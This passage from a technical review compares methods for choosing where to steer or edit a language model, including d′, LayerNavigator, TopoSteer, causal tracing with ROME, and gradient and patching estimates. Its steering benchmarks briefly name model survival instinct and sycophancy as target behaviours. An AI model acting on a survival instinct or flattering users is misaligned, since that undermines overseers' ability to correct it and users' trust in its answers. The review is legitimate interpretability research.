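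Random choice would also have been a fairly strong baseline. Three layers drawn at random from the 22 would include at least one between 11 and 18 about 76% of the time, and the validation set would then help to pick it out. The 83% and 97% figures therefore need to be compared with a baseline before anyone can say how much of the success is due to d′. Choosing layers by d′ could still help, because accuracy can vary a good deal within that range.

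### Open-ended answers

Steering a choice between A and B is easier to study than steering free text, so Hundia and colleagues repeated the experiment with full responses. They used a system prompt to instruct each model to show a behaviour or its opposite, then built steering vectors from the responses in three ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the steered responses for the behaviour and for fluency.

The fluency score was needed because broken text can still get a high behaviour score. One response that kept repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" scored 3 on a scale from −5 to 5 for accepting correction. The study excluded any combination of layer and strength that produced more than a few such responses.

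| Source of the activations | Highest-d′ layer, median share of best improvement | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answer | 83% | 97% |
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Averaging over the response, the most common method, worked best but still failed in some cases. For survival instinct in Llama, steering raised the score from 0.23 to 0.50 at the best of the top three layers, but to 0.76 at the best layer overall.

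The poor result for the last response token fits the idea that the best place to read a behaviour can differ from the best place to change it. For three behaviours in Qwen, d′ was highest at layers 24 to 30, while steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. By the end of a response, late layers may clearly represent what the model has just done, but intervening there may be too late to affect behaviour.

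The vectors taken just before the response had peak d′ values between 15.6 and 29.3 in the three models, compared with at most 6.9 for the averaged vectors, yet choosing layers by d′ worked slightly less well for the pre-response vectors. The contrast was confounded because all the positive examples for a behaviour shared one system prompt and all the negative examples shared another. Part of the separation could therefore come from the wording of the prompts. Values of d′ are comparable between layers only if the examples and token positions stay the same.

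### Checking individual answers

The position κ might also show whether steering worked on a particular input. Hundia and colleagues steered at the layer with the highest d′, recorded the answer, and ran the question and answer through the unsteered model. They checked whether κ was positive when the answer showed the behaviour and negative when it did not. They used the Matthews correlation to measure this agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and about 0 meaning chance.

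On multiple-choice questions, the correlation was between 0.92 and 1 for the three behaviours with a d′ of 5 or more (immediate rewards, accepting correction and hallucination), and between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. With open-ended responses, results varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector, so κ was not a reliable check.

Even the good results concern reading, since the method examines an answer the model has already given. For hallucination, the readings are almost perfect but the choice of layers is the worst, which is further evidence that reading and choosing where to intervene need separate tests.

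The best layer may also differ between inputs, which a single d′ per layer cannot capture. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose a layer for each prompt.

### LayerNavigator and random layers

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, combine the two properties that Braun and colleagues had linked to successful steering. They designed the score mainly for steering several layers at once and report better results than existing ways of choosing layers. Each layer's score is

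S = D + C

where D measures how well the groups separate and C how consistently the pairs agree. If δᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, then C is the average cosine similarity between δᵢ and v.

For groups of equal size, the separation term simplifies to

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

with d′ computed after rescaling each coordinate to unit variance. D is 0.50 when d′ is 2, 0.80 when it is 4 and 0.94 when it is 8. It therefore ranks layers in the same order as d′ but levels off, which gives consistency more influence among well-separated layers. For example, a layer with a d′ of 8 and a C of 0.5 scores 1.44, while one with a d′ of 4 and a C of 0.7 scores 1.50. LayerNavigator would choose the second.

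Nguyen and colleagues include the random baseline that the d′ study lacks. They steered five models towards six personality traits at a fixed strength of 1 and measured the average probability of the desired answer. The separation-only column uses a score like D and leaves out C.

| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Separation only | LayerNavigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
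| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

When Nguyen and colleagues steered one layer, choosing it by separation alone beat random choice in only two of the five models, and its average was slightly lower (76.5% against 76.6%). When they steered two or three layers at once, separation beat random choice in three of ten comparisons. LayerNavigator beat random choice in all five models with one layer, by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and in eight of the ten comparisons with two or three layers.

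These results weaken the case for d′ but don't refute it. Hundia and colleagues tuned the steering strength at each layer, up to 10. Nguyen and colleagues kept it at 1, which changed most of the models only slightly, and such small effects make it hard to tell good layers from average ones. Rescaling the coordinates can also change which layer has the highest d′. A fair test would add random and middle layers to Hundia and colleagues' experiment and try the same strengths for every method.

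### Rewarding spread instead of separation

Nguyen and colleagues argue that separation is the wrong property to measure. Their score, TopoSteer, treats the differences δᵢ as a cloud of points and adds up the lengths of the shortest set of links that connects them all, so a widely scattered cloud gets a high score.

A theorem shows that this score can rank layers in the opposite order from the separation score D. Suppose two layers have the same group means, but the spread of examples around those means is σ times as large at the second. The links are then σ times as long, while D falls from B/(B + W) to B/(B + σ²W), where B and W are the variation between and within groups at the first layer. The theorem does not establish which score better predicts steering results.

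The experimental case for spread is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Those figures match the version that first rescales every δᵢ to the same length and so measures only how much the directions vary. The main version, which also takes length into account, won seven, lost seven and tied one. This result does not fit well with the argument that the size of the cloud is what matters.

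Unlike LayerNavigator's consistency term, the direction-only version also favours layers where the pairs disagree. That preference conflicts with the findings of Braun and colleagues, although they compared behaviours at one layer.

Depth may explain part of TopoSteer's success. In the example that Nguyen and colleagues plot, the cloud spreads out with depth, so a score that rewards spread may favour later layers. For conscientiousness in Qwen-3B, TopoSteer's direction-only version chose layers 33 to 35, the last three in the network, and steering there gave the desired answer a probability of 84.9%. LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. In this case, a rule that always picked the last three layers would have done as well as TopoSteer.

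### When the wording of the examples changes

A layer score is of limited use if rewording the examples changes which layer it selects. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested this for LayerNavigator with six personality traits in five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They altered every question used to build the steering vectors, then recomputed the vectors and the scores. One method substituted synonyms, another also changed individual characters, and a third used BERT to suggest replacement words. All three had to keep each question's meaning similar.

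With the original questions and difference-of-means vectors, LayerNavigator's choice was within one layer of the best in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and trait, although it missed by 23 layers in one. A random layer would be at least seven layers from the best on average in any of these models. This is good evidence that the score locates useful layers, although this experiment also had no fixed-depth baseline.

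The altered questions moved the chosen layer by up to 17 layers according to the study's summary, though its detailed results include average shifts of 20 and 21. The largest shifts came with steering vectors other than difference-of-means vectors. For difference-of-means vectors, the average shift was about five layers and the largest about 11. The typical distance between the chosen layer and the best layer also grew, from one layer to about five.

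Some of this instability may arise because the best layer for steering also changes. The altered questions made steering much less effective, and when no layer works well, chance can decide which one ranks first. In one test that used a probe's weights as the steering vector, the chosen layer moved by 21 positions on average but was still only two layers from the best, so the best layer must have moved too.

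The changes also came from an algorithm that, for each question, searched for the replacements that most reduced the steered model's probability of giving the desired answer. They were very different from ordinary typing errors or paraphrases, so Le and Le measured something close to the worst case. The choice may be more stable under natural variation.

Researchers can easily check this for their own examples, because neither d′ nor LayerNavigator requires any steering. They can have a language model paraphrase the training pairs several times and recompute the scores for each version. If the top-scoring layer varies between 12 and 18, it makes sense to try steering at several layers in that range before choosing one.

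## Choosing a site by measured causal effect

Causal methods change an activation and measure the effect on the output, so they can distinguish networks P and Q from the first section, which d′ and the other geometric scores cannot do. But they predict an intervention's success only if the change they test resembles the change the researcher wants to make. The clearest evidence for this comes from knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to replace one fact with another.

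### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find the activations that carry a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. Run the prompt normally and record every activation. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
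3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the activation at one token and layer to its recorded value and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability has returned:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_normal − P_noisy)

If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.47, the tracing effect would be 0.51. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together, because a single layer may contribute too little to make a difference. Covering every token and layer takes a lot of computation, because a ten-token prompt in a 28-layer model needs 280 restored runs.

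### Tracing and editing in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose the layer for ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one weight matrix. ROME edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies good layers to edit. They used ROME to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly with a false one, in separate edits at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible.

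At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship with other measures of success, a second model, a second set of facts and another way of locating facts.

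They also tried four other editing tasks, in case tracing was better suited to one of them.

| Task | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even when the subject is noisy |

They combined the tasks with four editing methods, two of which changed five layers at once. The layer alone now explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

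Fact forcing was a partial exception. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the model for this task, tracing added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. Fact forcing is the task most like tracing, with the same noisy input and the same goal of recovering the true answer. But it has little practical use, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

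The regression mainly tests whether tracing can find the right layer for each fact. It treats every layer as a separate category, so it attributes any average difference between layers to the layer rather than to tracing. A researcher who wants one layer for all edits instead needs to know whether the average tracing profile identifies a good one.

### Two diffusion models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, then edited facts at every window of four adjacent layers. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, whereas most language models generate text from left to right. The rank correlation between the average profiles of tracing effect and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

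Unreliable tracing can't easily explain the low figure for Dream, because two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on setting parts of the network to zero, agreed with tracing in both models, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. The difference was in the editing, which in Dream continued to work well much later in the network, even though the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers.

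In Dream, editing worked where the tracing effect was highest, so tracing would have led a researcher to a good layer, though it would also have wrongly ruled out many later ones. A correlation across all layers can be low even when the top-ranked layer is a good choice, so a test of a selection method should also report how well the intervention works at the layer the method selects.

Editing a layer can change the model's answer even when tracing finds no effect there. Suppose layer 5 adds 2 units towards "France" to the residual stream and layer 12 adds nothing relevant. Restoring layer 12's output in a noisy run recovers none of the answer, so its tracing effect is 0. But if an edit makes layer 12 add 5 units towards "Italy", then "Italy" outscores "France" by 3 units. Tracing shows which layers carry the fact in a normal run, but an edit's success depends on what the layer can do once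 edited. Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The best token to edit can also differ from the one with the strongest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were strongest at the first token of the subject. Edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the subject's last token.

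An edit can fail even at a well-chosen site. In LLaDA, 92% of edits worked when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% when it was four. Park and Jo had optimised the edits with the whole answer blank, but LLaDA also has to work from partly filled answers during generation. Adding partly filled answers to the optimisation raised the success rate for four-token answers to 73% without changing which layers were edited.

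Park and Jo ultimately chose their layers with a direct sweep, which selected layers 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. In three further diffusion models, the best of five windows started at layers 4, 2 and 6, respectively. Editing layers 4 to 7 in all three would have succeeded for 95%, 94% and 84% of facts, compared with 95%, 96% and 91% at the best windows. The fixed choice would have been close to the best in the first two models. Some researchers still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, edits the run of adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect.

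### Estimating the effect of an edit

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, estimate which layer to edit from both the old answer and the new one. For each fact, they calculate how the model's loss on each answer would respond to small changes in a layer's weights θ. They choose the layer with the highest total

Σ ∇_θ loss(old answer) · ∇_θ loss(new answer)

This method requires no trial edits. In GPT-2 XL, it was 30 to 60 times faster than editing at every layer, whereas tracing sometimes took about as long as those edits.

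The gains in editing quality were smaller. In GPT-2 XL, editing at layers chosen by the gradient method gave an overall score 1.9% higher than editing at layers chosen by tracing, on average across datasets and editing methods. On one dataset, the gradient method also beat the average of three random layers by 3 to 8 percentage points in all three models tested. Datta and colleagues report that tracing beat random choice too, so it provides some useful information.

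In a harder test on biographical text, the gradient method still performed well below a sweep over single layers. Accuracy on the new answer was 68.9% with tracing, 74.8% with the gradient method and 82.6% at the best layer in the sweep.

Datta and colleagues also found that using the same layer for every fact in a model usually worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. A layer chosen by a sweep on 10% of a dataset generally worked well on the other 90%. Researchers who expect to make many edits can therefore run a small sweep once and reuse the result, which makes a shortcut for choosing the layer less valuable.

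### Estimating the effect of steering

A sweep is especially compute-intensive for free text. In *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2025) estimate each site's effect without generating new responses for each one. Suppose the goal is to make a model answer in verse. They collect a prose response and a verse response to the same question by prompting for each style. They then run the prose prompt, copy in one attention head's activation from the verse prompt, and measure how much more likely the verse response becomes relative to the prose one. They steer the heads with the largest effects.

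The full study, *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026), compared ways of choosing heads in three models and on three tasks: inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and writing in verse. A response counted as a success only if a language model gave it the highest score for each of intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
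| Copying activations | 40% |
| Gradient estimate of copying | 40% |
| Probe accuracy | 34% |
| Random choice | 27% |
| Removing each head in turn | 26% |

The original workshop abstract reported that all three causal methods beat the baselines, but in the full study, choosing sites by removing heads did no better than choosing at random. Measuring a causal effect is therefore not enough to identify a good site. Copying an activation from the verse prompt tests a change much closer to steering than removing a head does.

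The averages cover ten steering strengths and twelve fractions of heads, from 1% to 100%. They may understate the value of choosing heads well, because they include the case where every head is steered and the choice cannot matter. But for some models and tasks, steering all heads worked as well as steering selected ones. The study compared heads, so it gives only indirect evidence about choosing whole layers.

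Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, add the steering vector itself to blocks of five layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and choose a block by the measured change in the model's answers. This layer sweep uses a measure of success that takes little compute. They found that the best layer for steering could come well before the best layer for detecting the same behaviour. They also found that steering can change how a model judges a situation without producing the corresponding behaviour, so the measure has to match the researcher's goal.

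### Gradient approximations

Copying activations exactly requires a separate run for every site and prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If M is the quantity of interest, such as the relative probability of the verse response, and a and a′ are the original and copied activations, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the activation. For steering, αv replaces a′ − a. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues need two forward passes and one backward pass per example, however many sites they compare. A sweep of 32 layers at five strengths needs 160 steered runs per example, although shortlisting layers by d′ can reduce that number too.

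The gradient includes the vector's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. It would also distinguish networks P and Q, because in Q the gradient of the topic along the horizontal coordinate is 0.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the intervention. If a steering vector raises the log-odds of an answer from −6 to 2, the probability rises from 0.2% to 88%, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of only 2 percentage points. Measuring log-odds instead of probability would fix this example, but not nonlinearity elsewhere in the network, such as in attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight w becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/w), which is about 7 for a weight of 0.001. A strong intervention might produce that rise, but a gradient would predict little of its effect.

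Correcting attribution patching's errors takes little extra computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error comes from a second-order term, which it estimates with one more gradient-like calculation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and it corrects the estimates by measuring a few effects exactly. A researcher choosing a layer could similarly use gradients to shortlist layers and then steer at those.

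Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, choose which heads to steer using an estimate that takes even less compute. They calculate how strongly steering each head would push the output directly towards the first tokens of correct answers to maths problems, ignoring any effect through later layers. This needs no model runs beyond those used to build the steering vectors. Steering the chosen heads raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by an average of 16 percentage points across three models.

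By contrast, choosing heads by probe accuracy lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on harder problems from 40.8% to 23.6%. That baseline also steered along the probe's direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of heads. Random heads gave no reliable benefit, which is better evidence that the site mattered. Part of the gain may come from a change in format, since correct answers often began with "To", the opening of a written-out solution. Starting the answer with "To" without steering would help test this.

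### Controls for intervention tests

Adding any large vector to a model's activations can disturb its output, so a steering test needs random vectors of the same length as controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses these controls and fixes the direction, layer, token position and strength before the test answers are examined. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models infer facts from the form of drug names, controls for both direction and layer. Its learned direction at layer 8 changed up to 84% of answers in one group, while a random direction at layer 8 and a learned direction at layer 23 had almost no effect.

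A random vector is an easy control to beat because, in a layer with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to most directions the model uses. Difference-of-means vectors built from shuffled labels are a stricter control because they lie in directions along which activations vary. Another check is to reverse the sign of the vector being tested. *ChainSearch* (2026) did this on 512 reasoning problems and found that neither sign consistently worked better. Choosing heads by class separation also did not consistently beat choosing them at random.

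Comparing layers also requires a common unit of steering strength. Bajwa and Poesio scale each vector so that a strength of 1 moves the average negative example to the average positive one. Dutta and colleagues use standard deviations along the steering direction. Measured in standard deviations, the first unit is four times as large at a layer with a d′ of 8 as at a layer with a d′ of 2, so the choice of unit can change which layer looks best. Tuning the strength separately at each layer reduces this problem. Every method should also steer the same number of layers, which was not the case in the emotion experiment that compared one layer with four.

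The test data must be separate from the data used to choose the layer. Suppose 32 layers work equally well and the researcher tests each on 50 yes-or-no questions, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking layer will appear about 15 points better than it is. Testing on new kinds of prompt is stricter. With the best settings, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reduced sycophancy in 100% of responses about haiku, but in only 10% to 30% on other datasets. Even a random 3% of heads could achieve 100% on haiku, so that test could not identify the best heads.

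Researchers also need to measure side effects at each candidate site. In one of Datta and colleagues' comparisons, moving from the layer chosen by tracing to the one chosen by gradients raised edit accuracy from 82.6% to 84.3% but lowered the score for preserving unrelated knowledge from 38.9% to 27.9%.

Side effects of steering can be hard to notice. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements were linearly separable in a model's activations, yet a steering vector built from both did not appear to affect one more than the other. A test that includes only users' false statements could therefore count a model as less sycophantic when it has only become less willing to agree in general. The test should also include true statements.
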